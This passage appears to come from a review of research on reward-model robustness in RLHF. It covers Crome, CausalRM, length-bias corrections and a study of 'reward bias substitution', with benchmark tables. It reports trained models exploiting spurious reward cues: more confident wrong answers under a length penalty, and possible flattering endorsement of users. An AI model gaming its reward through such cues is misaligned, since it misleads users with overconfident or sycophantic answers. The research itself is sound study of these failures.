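In the second step, the language model writes a text to fit a label, as MNLI's crowdworkers did when they wrote hypotheses. If its improved versions are always longer, length becomes an artifact. The third step should counteract this by presenting the same two responses, with the same difference in length, as a tie. But a reward model could learn to ignore length only when neither response answers the question, and still rely on it otherwise.

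The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. RRM is an earlier method that pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts. All three models are Bradley–Terry models based on Gemma 2 9B.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
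| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, and much of the gain came from safety. It scored lower than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six combinations and on ordinary chat in five.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome and RRM on reWordBench, which changes the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In a version that compares two responses directly, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Crome's accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

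Best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, is closer to actual use. A larger N makes it more likely that the responses include one that the reward model overrates. With 4 responses, GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better than the ordinary model's in 28% of cases and worse in 14%, and the rest were ties. Crome kept its advantage with 32 responses, where the figures were 45% and 22%.

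Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its original style.

### Separating causal from non-causal information

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to remove spurious information inside the reward model. CausalRM splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into two parts. The score depends only on the part meant to be causal, and a penalty limits how much information this part can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. It must also be possible to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so that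 neither ends up empty.

It isn't obvious why this should work. If length predicts the preference in the training data, keeping it in the causal part improves the predictions, and training the second predictor removes it from the non-causal part. Nothing in the objective identifies length as spurious. The limit on information may discard weak cues, but a strong spurious cue could remain, because we can't tell from the data alone which cues are genuine.

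The results are still encouraging. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to both kinds with a probability of 30% in the test data. On test data from the original source, these changes lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. As in the flattery test, they added the phrase based on existing labels, so this is not evidence about features that human judges happen to like.

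CausalRM also did well on mathematics, where the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. The average score it gave hardly varied with solution length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of different lengths). A language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems similar to the training data, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. On other mathematics benchmarks, the two models solved 89.6% and 83.1%. CausalRM's lead over GoalRM, the best of the other methods tested, was only 1.5 points on the first set of problems and 1.1 on the second, so most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model did not require separating causal from non-causal information.

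### When length is a merit

A reward model that ignores length may be worse than one that relies on it a little. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites a test of two methods for removing length bias. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where judges favoured the longer response. The paper also cites work finding that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

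The independence penalties can't make this distinction. If better answers tend to be longer, both penalties can count against a reward model that judges only content, just as they can count against a classifier when the feature is related to the meaning.

Rewriting responses can be more precise, because an editor can lengthen a response without adding content. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses responses rewritten to be longer or more flattering to test for spurious correlations. A good reward model should score the padded version no higher than the original, but should still reward a longer response that adds something useful.

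### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues object more broadly that spurious features are correlated with one another, so a language model that can no longer gain reward from one may start exploiting another. They call this reward bias substitution.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model from the Skywork series and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

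| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model gave more wrong answers to open questions while expressing more confidence in them. Training without the length penalty had no such effect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality and that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages hedging.

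The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that can't be detected by measuring length alone. The evidence that confidence replaced length as a source of reward is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not directly test whether the trained model was gaining more reward from confidence. The penalty may have damaged open-ended answers in some other way. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the study covers only one language model, one reward model and one training dataset. A fixed penalty per token is cruder than an independence penalty or Crome, and those methods might have different side effects.

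Flattery could be another substitute. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the model did not become significantly more likely to change its answers when a user objected.

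Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has worked, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four starting models that share one reward model, one correction and one test set. The correction succeeds cleanly for one model. For two others it shifts reliance to another feature, with a net gain in quality for only one of them. For the fourth it lowers quality without any such shift. The outcomes differ because training builds on the responses each starting model already tends to write, and the test set doesn't contain those responses.

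They then tested two published corrections for length by having five reward models pick the best of 64 responses. One correction subtracts the score expected for a response's length from its actual score. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the models choose only among responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Two of the reward models picked worse responses with the correction than without it.

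The other correction, from a team that includes several of the same researchers, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models. This result is the paper's best evidence against the objection, because it shows that correcting a single bias can bring a net gain. It doesn't rule out substitution, since the test did not measure confidence or flattery in the selected responses.

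Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule it out. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or train language models from at least two different starting models, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. If quality falls, they suggest applying only part of the correction. The original correction was too strong if some weaker version improves quality, but if none does, the feature probably carried real information.
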